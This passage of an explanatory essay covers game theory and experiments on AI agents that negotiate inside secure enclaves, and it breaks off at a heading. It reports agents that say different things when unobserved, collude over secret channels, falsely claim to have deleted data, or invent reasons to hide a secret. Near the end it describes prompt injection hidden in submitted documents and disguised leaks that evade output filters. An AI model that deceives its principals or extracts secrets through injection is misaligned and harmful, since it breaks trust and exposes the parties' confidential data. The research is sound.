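A pharmacist who forgets the customer charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average. In the better-known, reverse version of this problem, a monopolist is tempted to cut prices after its keenest customers have bought. Customers therefore wait, so the monopolist would like to commit to not cutting prices.

Schlegel and Sun list the monopolist among the cases in which forgetting makes the outcome more efficient. It doesn't in the pharmacy example, because the customer's average gain falls by 0.075, from 0.325 to 0.25, while the pharmacist's rises by only 0.05.

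In some of their other games, too, forgetting mainly helps the player who forgets. A carpet seller asks for $10,000, and a customer who would pay up to $12,000 offers $4,000. Either of them might be a stubborn type who never gives in, so both pretend to be stubborn and waste time. If the customer takes the pill X and forgets how long they have been haggling, the seller can't wear the customer down and sells the carpet for $4,000 without delay. But Schlegel and Sun construct this equilibrium for a case where only the customer has the pill, whereas an enclave would offer both sides the ability to forget.

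In another game, a company considers entering a market. Paying to enter normally signals that the newcomer intends to take the most profitable segment, so the established firm leaves that segment to it. If the established firm has arranged to forget whether its rival is new, the signal has no effect. The newcomer can then expect only the smaller segment, so it stays out.

Forgetting sometimes works only if the whole group does it. The mafia extorts a different shop every day and kills owners who offer too little, so that later owners will pay more. If all the owners take X together, in front of the mafia, later owners can't react to earlier murders, so the mafia gains nothing from killing and accepts low offers. A single owner who forgets achieves nothing. A mediation service that deleted every session could similarly stop a large buyer from building a reputation for walking out, although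 it would also let cheats start each session with a clean record.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) contains a cleaner example of mutual benefit. Alice gives an investment bot a free trial and, if it goes well, her money. A bot that can't tell the two stages apart stays honest in both, because if it tried to cheat, it would too often do so during the trial, when there is nothing to steal. A bot with a memory would behave well in the trial and then steal the money. Alice anticipates this and never starts the trial, so both lose. Berker and colleagues prove that giving one player a perfect memory can cause arbitrarily large losses for everyone.

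They also prove that calculating how much a player gains from memory is NP-hard, even in games with one player, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. A designer can work out a small example like Alice's by hand, but has no efficient general method for deciding what the agents in a complicated market should forget.

### Loyal agents, complete deletion and a single session

Models of this kind identify conditions that are sufficient for a result. In the setting that Stephenson and colleagues describe, preventing expropriation is enough to bring about disclosure, without patents or goodwill. The models can't establish how often real agents and real hardware meet the conditions. Even the tolerable errors of 0.4 and 0.6 follow from the assumed uniform distributions, and nobody measured them on an agent. (Researchers have since given the same bargaining story to language models,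 as in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026).)

One condition is that the agent is loyal to its principal. In the model, the agent's errors average out to zero, but an agent that the other side has tricked or bribed errs in the same direction every time. Stephenson and colleagues suggest correcting a known bias through instructions, for example by telling an agent that overpays to aim lower. The principal has to notice the bias first, but after a session in the enclave it sees only the price or the lack of a deal. The 2026 paper on *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, a test of agents that bargain for simulated users, concludes that reaching an agreement does not certify that an agent represented its user faithfully. The budget cap still limits how much the agent can overpay, whatever the cause.

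Another condition is that deletion leaves no information behind. The bargaining model hardly tests this, because the recipe is always worth more to the engine maker than to the laboratory. With perfect agents, every session therefore ends in a deal and the enclave never deletes anything. With imperfect agents, some deals fail, but only through random errors unrelated to the recipe's value, so a failure reveals nothing about it. In the merger example, by contrast, the buyer raised its estimate of the seller's lowest price after hearing "no deal". The two cases differ because both sides of the merger have secrets, while the engine maker in the model has none.

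Finally, the models allow only one session, and a player can take X only once. Schlegel and Sun point to one-time programs, which run once and then delete their secrets. But practical versions depend on enclaves, so they don't provide independent protection.

The reassuring result about errors would no longer hold if the laboratory could repeat sessions. With θ = 0.7, errors of up to 0.3 and a recipe worth 0.5, the correct price is 0.35. The laboratory can tell its agent to exit and come back until the other agent overpays by nearly the maximum, which brings the price close to 0.65. The engine maker then loses about 0.15, even though errors of this size are below the 0.36 at which it should break even. Its own agent can't detect the repetition because it keeps no memory of earlier sessions. The engine maker has to count the sessions itself, outside the enclave, and refuse to start another.

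## Formal limits that remain when secrecy is perfect

Suppose nobody can break the enclave, it deletes what it should, and the agents are loyal and never make mistakes. The principals still decide whether to take part, what their agents tell the program, and what to do once they have its answer. Game theorists have long studied these decisions by imagining a mediator that never leaks or cheats, so their results apply to a perfect enclave.

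### Honest reports and obedient players

Suppose two firms sell competing products and neither knows the other's production cost. Each reports its cost to a program in an enclave, and the program privately recommends a price to each firm. The program can't verify the reported costs or make the firms charge the recommended prices.

The economists Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges worked out in the 1980s what such a mediator can achieve. An arrangement is a communication equilibrium if every player does best by reporting truthfully and following the recommendation, provided that the others do so too. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, express this as one inequality. Slightly simplified, it is

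U(θ; θ, follow) ≥ U(θ; θ′, δ) for all θ, θ′ and δ

where θ is what the player privately knows, θ′ is what it reports, δ is any rule for turning the recommendation into an action, and U is the player's average payoff. The left side is the payoff from reporting honestly and doing as recommended. The right side allows any lie together with any response to the recommendation.

If θ′ = θ, the inequality reduces to obedience, meaning an honest player has no reason to depart from the recommendation. If δ is "follow", the inequality means a player who intends to follow the recommendation can't gain by lying. Checking the two cases separately isn't enough, because a lie and a disobedient action can pay off together when neither would alone. For example, a firm with a cost of $10 might report $14 so that the program recommends a higher price to its rival. In Dai and Merotto's model, the lying firm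 then does best to charge $2 less than its own recommendation.

This temptation makes the program useless to the two firms. Dai and Merotto prove that when costs are private information, every communication equilibrium leads to the same prices as no communication, whatever the distribution of costs. A low-cost firm gains the most from a higher rival price, since it earns a bigger margin on each extra customer. To keep that firm honest, the program would have to set a higher rival price when a firm reports a low cost. But if both firms follow their recommendations, the rival's price is higher when a firm reports a high cost. The result holds even if the program can charge or pay firms according to their reports.

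Firms that know each other's costs but not each other's demand can sometimes do better. A firm that reports weak demand faces a lower rival price on average, but it learns more about what the rival will charge. This trade-off is worthwhile only if demand can fall far below its average. For two firms with no production costs and a moderate link between their prices (r = 1/4 in the paper's notation), Dai and Merotto's formula requires the lowest possible demand, measured at prices of zero, to be less than a fifth of the average.

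Under the revelation principle, one honest report and one recommendation per player can achieve any equilibrium outcome that a long dialogue with a mediator can. A conversation with even a very capable language model is therefore subject to the same inequality. Players can't avoid it by staying silent either, because the mediator can treat a missing report as a default report, as it does in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023).

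### When both sides have a secret price

In the merger, the program could hold both the shares and the money, so neither company could disobey it. Getting both companies to report honestly would still be a problem. Suppose the smaller company is worth *c* to its owners and *v* to the buyer, and each side knows only its own figure.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a case like this in which *v* and *c* are independent and their possible ranges overlap, so that a deal may or may not make sense. They proved that no trading rule can meet all of these conditions:

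- Both sides do best by reporting honestly.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside adds money.
- The company changes hands whenever v > c, and only then.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa (2026) extends the question to deals over several assets, such as patent portfolios, and mentions mergers as an example of negotiations where payments are central.

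The case where *v* and *c* are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 shows where the difficulty comes from. Write *g* for the gain v − c. Positive gains have density 1 − g, so a rule that completed every good deal would produce an average gain per session of

∫₀¹ g(1 − g) dg = 1/6

The program can make the buyer honest by charging it *c*, so that the buyer's own report affects only whether the deal happens. It can make the seller honest in the same way, by paying it *v*. Each side then gains *v* − *c*, but the deal creates only *v* − *c* in total, so the program has to cover the shortfall. This subsidy averages 1/6 per session, and no other fully efficient rule needs a smaller one.

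Without a subsidy, the program has to reject some good deals, and it does best to reject the least valuable. Each side must keep enough profit to make honesty worthwhile. In the uniform case, there is enough to go round only if completed deals have an average gain of at least 1/2. If the program accepts only gains of at least *t*, the average among accepted deals is t + (1 − t)/3. Setting this equal to 1/2 gives t = 1/4. The best rule therefore trades only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4, and it produces

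∫ g(1 − g) dg from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

or about 0.141, compared with 0.167 at full efficiency. If the company is worth at most 100 million dollars to either side, every deal with a gain of less than 25 million falls through. These are 7 out of 16 good deals, but because they are the smallest, the loss is only about 16% of the total gain.

The program described earlier, which sets the price halfway between the two reported figures, can achieve this result, but not with honest reports. In one equilibrium, the buyer reports 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller reports 2c/3 + 1/4. A buyer with a value of 90 million then reports about 68 million, and a seller with a value of 70 million reports about 72 million. The program announces "no deal", and the two sides miss a gain of 20 million. To do as well on average, a program that got honest figures without a subsidy would also have to reject this deal.

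A much simpler program could offer a fixed price of 50 million and ask both sides for a yes or no. Neither side has a reason to lie, and the average gain is 1/8, three quarters of the full 1/6. Companies that worry about how much the answer reveals might sensibly accept 1/8 instead of 9/64.

The theorem also assumes that the value of an extra dollar never changes for either side. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* constructs an efficient rule for traders for whom it does change, partly by letting chance decide who gets the good when they value it almost equally. This result probably matters more to a family selling its house than to two large companies.

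### Why the recipe sale escapes

In the model of Stephenson and colleagues, perfect agents always reach a deal. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the engine maker's agent reads the recipe and sees its value instead of relying on a report. The laboratory's alternative is a known share of that value, so once the agent has read the recipe, neither side has a private valuation to misstate. The recipe is also always worth more to the engine maker.

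Suppose instead that the laboratory could sell to someone else but can't prove how much it would get. The engine maker sees that the recipe is worth 0.8 to it and thinks the other offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.8. If the engine maker can name the price, it does best to offer 0.4, and the deal fails half the time. A fixed price of 0.8 would still be efficient because it guarantees a deal, but it would give the laboratory all of the gain.

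The full theorem applies if the engine maker also has a private valuation and the deal might not be worth making. The engine maker may be close to finishing its own alloy, for example, or may expect to sell fewer engines than the market expects. Reading the recipe doesn't reveal any of this to the laboratory.

### What refusing to enter reveals

A firm that wants to keep a secret can decline to send an agent, but its refusal may give the secret away. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the basic argument, which economists call unravelling, in 1981. Suppose suppliers have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and can prove them inside an enclave at no cost. If all of them stay away, a buyer assumes an average score of 50, so suppliers above 50 have a reason to enter. The average among the rest then falls to 25, which gives everyone above 25 a reason to enter, and so on until only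 the worst supplier has nothing to gain.

In Arrow's market, good sellers left because they couldn't prove their quality without giving away the information they were selling. A trusted execution environment lets them prove it safely, which exposes the bad sellers, who can't. *Conditional Recall* notes that unravelling results assume that nobody can undo a disclosure, and suggests that deletion may change those results. Deletion could well make refusal more suspicious, since a seller can no longer justify it by saying that it would lose control of its data.

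*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews cases in which unravelling stops early. In one, the buyer doesn't know whether a supplier can prove anything. Suppose half of the suppliers, regardless of quality, have no audited records. Those with records then disclose only scores above about 41, because that is the average score of everyone who stays silent. As more suppliers get records and access to an enclave, the buyer infers a lower score from silence.

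The cost of entering the enclave has a similar effect. If it is equivalent to 10 points of quality, suppliers scoring below 20 stay out. A supplier scoring exactly 20 does equally well either way, because entering leaves it with 10 after the cost, and 10 is the average score of the suppliers that stay out.

A supplier may also have good reason to withhold some information from the buyer. If it proves its exact production cost, the buyer can offer that amount and no more. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that full disclosure is no longer inevitable in such situations, and that in some equilibria the informed side does worse than if it had no evidence to show. Access to an enclave can therefore leave a supplier worse off, even if the enclave never leaks.

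Even a supplier that enters may show only its best results. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who can run extra experiments in private and choose which results to show. If selective disclosure would benefit the sender and the receiver is unsure enough about how many experiments the sender could run, the sender does worse than if it could commit to showing everything.

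### Disclosure in return for a commitment

Evidence for one fact sometimes exposes a second fact that the other side could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 2 is either strong or weak, and it has a vulnerable spot in one of two places. Inspectors who assess its strength will also find the vulnerable spot.

For example, suppose a strong country 2 wins a war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, the two types are equally likely, and each side loses 0.1 of the territory's value by fighting. Country 1's best offer is 0.2 of the territory, which is just enough for a weak country 2 to accept. A strong one expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, so it fights. If it let the inspectors in, it would get an offer of 0.6 but then suffer a surprise attack on its vulnerable spot, so it prefers war.

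Now suppose country 2 can disclose everything on the condition that country 1 has bound itself to offer 0.7 and not to attack. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 keeps 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would expect from a war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise this with what they call commitment devices. Each player submits a device that determines, based on the devices the others submit, who learns that player's secret and how that player acts. If all players submit the agreed devices, they share their secrets with one another and carry out the plan. If one player doesn't, the others share their secrets only among themselves and punish that player.

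Their theorem is that such devices can support any achievable set of payoffs in which every player, whatever its secret, gets at least what it could secure under punishment:

x(t) ≥ max E[u(t, a, τ)], taking the maximum over the player's actions a

Here *t* is the player's secret, x(t) is the player's payoff under the plan, and τ is the joint punishment the others use to hold the player's payoff down. The average is over the others' secrets, which the punished player doesn't know. All efficient outcomes that meet this condition are possible, including those that Myerson and Satterthwaite rule out.

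The result depends on strong assumptions, including that players can prove their secrets. Otherwise a weak country would claim to be strong and collect 0.7. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, had already analysed commitments without such proof and found that payoffs must also leave no player with a reason to lie, so the earlier limits apply again.

Disclosure must also be conditional when proving one fact exposes another. A workshop version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), considers what happens if country 2 can prove its strength without revealing the vulnerable spot. Country 2 then does so whenever it is strong, so the other country can infer weakness from silence, and the two avoid war without conditional disclosure.

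Finally, the devices must control what players do and recognise one another. In the basic theorem, a device cooperates only with the exact devices in the agreed plan. DiGiovanni and Clifton also build a more flexible version from programs that simulate one another. To avoid simulating forever, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A cheat can exploit this, but with ε = 0.01 gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

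DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest protecting secrets while programs read each other's code by putting copies of the agents in a "secure box" that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out something another agent has refused to disclose. An enclave is an obvious candidate for the box. They add that today's institutions and AI systems lack the transparency and commitment abilities their paper assumes. Attested code would provide some of the transparency, but it wouldn't provide the ability to commit a country's army, for example, because the army would not be under the box's control.

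### What happens after the session

An enclave can enforce promises only about things it holds. It can release a deposit, destroy a decryption key, or sign a payment when a condition is met, but it can't stop the engine maker from passing the recipe to a subsidiary or a company from cutting its prices the next day.

Keeping the dangerous secret inside the enclave is often the better solution. The two countries could send the inspectors' findings to an enclave that outputs only the split of the territory. If country 2 received 0.7 of the territory, country 1 would learn that its opponent is strong, but not where the vulnerable spot is. Country 1 would keep the agreement out of self-interest, because 0.3 of the territory is better than a war worth 0.2, and by assumption, attacking one of the two places at random loses more than it gains on average. *Conditional Recall* proposes a similar arrangement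 in which generals inspect each other's bases and then forget what they saw.

The sale of a recipe can't end with only a short output, because the buyer needs the recipe itself. In a merger the output can be short, but the companies still know that they talked. *Conditional Recall* points out that news of a buyer's interest can raise the target's share price, and the target's managers can leak that news without having seen any documents from the session.

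The parties can use deposits to deter misconduct outside the enclave. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) counts payments that depend on outcomes among the commitments that others can verify afterwards. Suppose a buyer could make 20 million dollars by poaching the seller's customers after failed talks, and the seller could prove it half of the time. The buyer would have to deposit 40 million dollars for the expected loss to equal the gain. But someone has to tell the enclave that poaching took place. If a court does this, the parties again depend on the slow and costly enforcement that they hoped to avoid.

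### Side agreements

The inequality for a communication equilibrium covers only the case where one player cheats while everyone else stays honest. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem has the same restriction. Its punishment targets a single deviator and can be arbitrary if two players deviate together.

The subsidised merger program is vulnerable to collusion. It charges the buyer the figure the seller reports and pays the seller the figure the buyer reports, so neither has a reason to lie alone. But if the buyer reports 100 million and the seller reports zero, the company changes hands, the buyer pays nothing, and whoever funds the subsidy pays the seller 100 million. The buyer and seller can then split the money outside the enclave.

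An enclave can also harm people who don't use it. In an all-pay auction, a common model of lobbying, both competitors pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss two firms that each privately value the prize at between 0 and 1. A firm with a value of 0.8 bids 0.32 and expects a profit of 0.32. If the firms can prove their values and commit to their bids, the one with the lower value bids nothing and the other bids a token amount. The firm with a value of 0.8 then expects a profit of almost 0.64, and the recipient of the bids gets almost nothing.

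Dai and Merotto have a similar concern. They cite RealPage, whose software combined confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents. They also show that useful communication is harder to sustain when fewer firms have access to the mediator, and mention an Australian petrol retailer that lost access to a price-sharing platform while its competitors kept theirs. In their model, firms with private information about demand may be unable to raise their joint profit through a mediator because it is hard to get them to report honestly. An enclave that verified the reports would remove this obstacle, and it could also hold the deposits that keep a cartel together.

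### How far proof and escrow help

Some of these limits arise because reports can't be verified and promises can't be enforced. Enclaves can address these limits by making reports verifiable and promises enforceable.

If the program can verify what players tell it, they no longer need a reason to be honest. In Dai and Merotto's model, they then need only a reason to obey it. Firms with private demand can raise their joint profit by sharing information, even where demand never falls far enough below its average for unverified reports to work. Proof doesn't help firms with private costs in the same way. Earlier research that Dai and Merotto cite found that a firm competing on price does best to conceal its costs, even if it could commit to revealing them. An outsider can sign records of orders or test results, but can't certify the most a buyer would pay for a company. Proof therefore narrows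 the gap that Myerson and Satterthwaite found but rarely closes it. It also strengthens unravelling, because a supplier that could easily have had its records signed has no innocent explanation for staying away.

Escrow ensures obedience when the action is a payment or the release of a key. It also stops a party from backing out after learning the price. Shimer and Werning found in *Efficiency and Information Transmission in Bilateral Trading* that without this protection, the best trading arrangement may have to conceal what the traders know if one side's information affects the value to the other. But escrow does not get around the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, because the theorem already assumes that the program controls both the good and the money.

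Committing before learning private information can help where proof and escrow can't. Dai and Merotto consider firms that decide whether to give a mediator access to their information before they know what it will show. With that access, the mediator doesn't need honest reports. A related arrangement would work for companies that expect to trade often and can't prove their valuations. Before either side knows its valuation for a particular deal, each pays a fee of 1/12 into a fund. Together the fees cover the average subsidy of 1/6, so the program can complete every mutually beneficial trade. Each side still expects to gain 1/12. The fund needs reserves for sessions with large gains, and a buyer and seller who collude to misreport their valuations could still empty it.

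## Experiments on whether agents disclose more inside an enclave

In the bargaining model, a laboratory that can rely on the enclave does best by letting the buyer's agent see the whole recipe. A language model acting for the laboratory may behave differently because it cannot directly detect whether it is running in an enclave. Its computation is the same on an ordinary server, so its only evidence is the text in its input. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park tested how models react to such text.

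They gave each model the role of a seller's agent and had a buyer's agent ask it for the full technical details of an invention. In the prompt they summarised the argument of Stephenson and colleagues that enclaves make disclosure safe, along with the warning that real enclaves are not perfectly secure. They told the agent to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks. They then varied the evidence about the environment:

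- With no enclave, they told the agent that it was not in one and that its messages might leak.
- With a bare claim, they told it that it was in an enclave that erases all messages if there is no deal.
- With a passing attestation, they made the same claim and required the agent to call a verification tool before answering. The tool reported a valid Intel TDX attestation with up-to-date firmware and the expected measurement.
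- With a failing attestation, the prompt was the same but the tool reported a failure.

Each of ten models answered five times for each of ten inventions under each condition, for 2,000 runs in all. Claude Opus 4.6 compared each answer with a list of the invention's secret details and scored it from 0 to 1. An answer that named the general approach scored about 0.2, and one that revealed every detail scored 1.

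The average score was 0.303 with no enclave, 0.445 with an unsupported claim of an enclave, 0.468 with a passing attestation and 0.091 with a failing attestation. The average with a passing attestation was only 0.023 higher than with an unsupported claim.

### Differences between models

That small average hides large and opposite reactions. The last column of the table is an index explained below.

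| Model | No enclave | Bare claim | Attestation passes | Attestation fails | Reliance index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 | 0.54 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 | 0.47 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 | 0.60 |
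| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 | −0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 | −0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 | −0.81 |

Seven models disclosed more after a passing attestation than after a bare claim, and three disclosed less. Disclosure rose by 0.403 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell by 0.531 for GPT-4o. At least half of GPT-4o's answers after a passing attestation revealed nothing. In the GPT, Gemini and Grok families, the newer model responded more favourably to a passing attestation than the older one, so the worst reactions may be disappearing. But Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest models in the test, still revealed only a quarter of the details.

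Bottazzi and Park summarise each model's reaction in an attestation reliance index. If *d* is the average disclosure in each condition, the index for a passing result is

(d_pass − d_claim) / (|d_claim − d_none| + |d_pass − d_claim|)

For GPT-4o this gives

(0.219 − 0.750) / (|0.750 − 0.629| + |0.219 − 0.750|) = −0.531 / 0.652 = −0.81

A value near 1 means that the attestation raised disclosure and the claim had little effect. A value near 0 means that the claim accounted for almost all of the increase in disclosure, and a negative value means that the passing attestation reduced disclosure.

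The index is easy to misread because it is a ratio. Grok 3 never revealed much, but it has the highest value because the bare claim changed its disclosure by only 0.003. GPT-5.2 has an index near zero, yet it disclosed 0.926 after a passing attestation, closer to full disclosure than any other model. It also disclosed 0.587 after reading that its messages might leak, which is a serious fault in a seller's agent. In theory, an agent's disclosure should rise from 0 without an enclave to 1 with one, but the largest rise, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, was only 0.484.

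### Why a passing result persuades less

All ten models disclosed less after a failing attestation than with no enclave. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models are reliable at detecting danger but not at verifying safety.

Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. The tool's result is only text, and a dishonest host could fake a pass but would have no reason to fake a failure. Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance that it is in a genuine enclave, that genuine enclaves always pass, and that half of all insecure hosts fake a pass. After a pass, the probability of a genuine enclave is

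0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

and after a failure it is zero. A sensible agent would therefore react about three times as strongly to the failure.

This doesn't explain GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, which disclosed less than with the bare claim whether the check passed or failed. If a failure makes a genuine enclave less likely, a pass must make it more likely, so a pass shouldn't have reduced disclosure. The tool call itself may have caused the drop, perhaps by drawing attention to the danger or by turning the answer into a report on the check. The experiment had no condition in which the agent had to call an unrelated tool, which would have helped to separate these effects.

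Comparing the passing and failing results avoids the problem because the prompts are identical. Every model disclosed more after a pass, by 0.377 on average. The paper gives 0.354 for this comparison, but that is the difference between the bare claim and the failing attestation. The models seem to understand the result, even if some react badly to having to ask for it.

### What the scores measure

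Neither the enclave nor the attestation was real, but this is less of a problem because a model in a real enclave would receive the same kind of text. However, a model that suspects it is being tested may see no reason to protect an imaginary invention. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) often saw models in a simulated office remark that they might be in a test.

The experiment also lacks a neutral condition. The agents with no enclave read an explicit warning about leaks, so part of the 0.142 rise from that condition to the bare claim may come from the warning rather than from trust in the claim.

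The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the ten sellers. It was given a list of facts to look for. This left less room for favouritism than judging overall quality would have, but Bottazzi and Park do not report checking its scores against scores from humans.

A larger problem is that the experiment uses disclosure as a proxy for what the model believes about its environment. A seller's agent may believe it is in an enclave and still hold back details until it hears a price. Because the experiment scores only the agent's first reply, Claude Opus 4.6's low scores could mean either that it was distrustful or that it was revealing its secrets in stages.

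More disclosure does not always lead to better deals. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes auctions between language models that started with rough rankings of values and costs. Giving both sides the exact figures reduced the total gains for the GPT models and Grok but increased them for Gemini.

Researchers can't score how much a seller's agent discloses in a working enclave, because nobody outside can read its reply. If they add a log, the agents are no longer in the environment that the prompt describes. Bottazzi and Park leave this as an open question. One partial solution would be to put the judge inside the enclave too and release only an average score over many sessions with made-up inventions. The researchers would then have to trust a judge whose work they couldn't check. They could also compare how often deals close and at what price, which both principals learn anyway, but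 that would not reveal how much the agents had disclosed.

### Confidential channels in games and debates

Before this experiment, Bottazzi and Park had tried to measure the benefits of such an enclave more directly. They first built a dating-style app that reveals parts of two people's private profiles only if the two are compatible, but the profiles varied too much for consistent scoring. They then tried Diplomacy, a board game in which players keep their plans secret, form alliances and often betray them. Language models negotiated as usual in one version of the game, while in the other they had access to a protected zone that would not leak their plans if they failed to reach a formal pact.

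The models with the protected zone formed fewer and weaker alliances, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly. Bottazzi and Park suspected that the agents had not recognised the protection, so they ran the attestation experiment.

This result is informal, and they don't say how many games they ran or how they measured the strength of an alliance. They also used a modified copy of AI Diplomacy, a project from the media company Every, in which players can already send each other private messages. The usual version therefore also had some secrecy, and the protected zone mainly added a condition on what happened to the talks. The extra procedure may simply have hindered the players.

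In the group games of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), private messages raised cooperation much less than public ones did. Models cooperated 59% of the time without communication, 70% with private messages alone and 92% with public messages. Gemini cooperated less with private messages (31.5%) than without communication (55.5%). Private messages led to side deals and promises that nobody could enforce. An enclave could enforce some of those promises, so the comparison with Diplomacy is only partial.

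In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), other agents readily used a secret channel while playing the bluffing game Liar's Bar. They revealed their own cards to a partner in about four out of five messages on that channel.

Agents seem to answer differently in private more often when they have a reason to want secrecy. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, ran 750 debates with ten models. In each round the agent gave a public answer and another that, according to the prompt, its partner would never see. Without added social pressure, the targeted agent took different positions in the two answers about 3% of the time. When disagreeing in public could harm its career or funding, this rose to roughly 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its position in over 90% of those cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 in about 9%.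 The agents were expressing opinions and had no trade secrets to protect, but many of them responded to a promise of confidentiality that came without proof.

Models also respond to unverified descriptions of the other party. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found that raising the trust between agents made them share more than their task required. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, changed one sentence to describe the recipient of personal data as an AI agent instead of a human user. Across four models from 2024, the share of plain-text answers that leaked data rose from 83.3% to 94.8%. The starting rate was high because the requests were deliberately difficult. The difference almost vanished when the models had to answer in JSON, a structured data format. For GPT-4o, describing the recipient as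 a human engineer also increased leakage, so the technical setting may matter more than whether the recipient is a machine.

An agent might disclose more in an enclave negotiation just because the other party is always an AI agent, even if the enclave is fake.

### Letting code verify the enclave

The agent does not need to judge the attestation. A language model is bad at checking digital signatures, and a dishonest host controls the text that the model reads. In the session described earlier, the laboratory checks the attestation before it sends anything, so an agent in a fake enclave never receives a recipe it could reveal. The laboratory can run this check with an ordinary program on its own computer.

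Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built this kind of check into a chat system. The user's software exchanges keys with a remote enclave and checks that the enclave has a genuine Nvidia H100 in confidential mode. Only the enclave can decrypt the messages. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a similar client, which sends a request only after checking the attestation and confirming that the measurement is on its own approved list. Operating rules and prices arrive later as authenticated inputs, so updating them doesn't alter the measurement. A laboratory could update its lowest price in the same way.

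Once the recipe is inside the enclave, the agreed program can pass it directly to the buyer's agent. The seller's agent would then bargain only over the price, and its opinion of the hardware would no longer matter.

The verification program must also be correct, which is why *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) includes it in the code that users must trust. If the verification program checked the signature but did not compare the measurement with the expected value, it would send the recipe to any program in a genuine enclave.

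When each agent runs in its own enclave, both sides need such a check. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a protocol for communication between agents in which a kernel beneath each agent exchanges the challenges and keeps the private keys. Forough and colleagues describe Omega, a system in which each agent's messages include a cryptographic commitment to its full software configuration, so its partners can verify the agent before letting it join.

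Ordinary code can also control when an agent discloses something. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes placing a program between two negotiators to reject messages that break the rules, such as a sealed bid revealed too early. The program checks a message's format and whether it follows the rules, but not what the text means, so it could miss a secret in a free-text field.

The program should also handle deletion. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent that had promised to keep a secret claimed to have deleted the email containing it. The agent had only wiped its local email setup, and the message remained in the mailbox on the provider's server.

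The seller's agent must still keep some information secret, such as the lowest price it would accept. Labelling data as confidential is a weak safeguard. In *PrivacyPeek* (2026), such labels improved the behaviour of only three agents by 3% or more, and most of the others treated the labels as a cue to engage with the content.

Direct orders to keep a secret work much better. Taraz and colleagues had agents assign work for employees, two of whom had privately refused to work with a colleague because of past harassment. Without instructions about confidentiality, 71% of the agents revealed this refusal. A general instruction cut that to 29%, and a strong, specific one to 1%. But agents often protected the secret by misleading the others. With the general instruction, 107 of the 135 open-weight agents that tried to avoid the colleague made false claims or presented a true but minor reason as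 the main one. A seller's agent under strict orders to hide the seller's lowest price might likewise invent a rival offer.

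## Experiments on extracting a counterparty's secrets from the mediator

Once the seller's ledger is inside the enclave, the buyer can try to extract its contents through the mediator. In the merger example, the buyer's agent can submit documents and receive an answer over an encrypted channel. If it gets the mediating model to mention the seller's largest customer, the enclave encrypts that name and delivers it to the buyer. This leak can occur even when the hardware works as designed, because isolation and memory encryption keep out the machine's operator, whereas the buyer is a legitimate participant who receives the secret in the permitted output.

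Duddu and He treat a language model that runs in an enclave without further protection as an insecure baseline. Under hostile questioning, some of their unprotected models leaked a secret in every answer.

### Direct requests, hidden instructions and disguised answers

The buyer's agent can ask for the customer list and give a plausible reason, such as a check required by its auditors. It can also hide the request in a document it submits, such as its merger plan. The mediator has to read what both sides submit, and a language model cannot reliably separate text it should analyse from instructions it should follow. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw through which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. Attestation would not reveal such an attack, because the program and the model are still the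 ones both sides agreed on.

A filter that searches the answer for protected names can miss a disguised leak. The model might describe the customer as "the largest hospital group in the north", translate the name or spell it out letter by letter.

### Repeated probing

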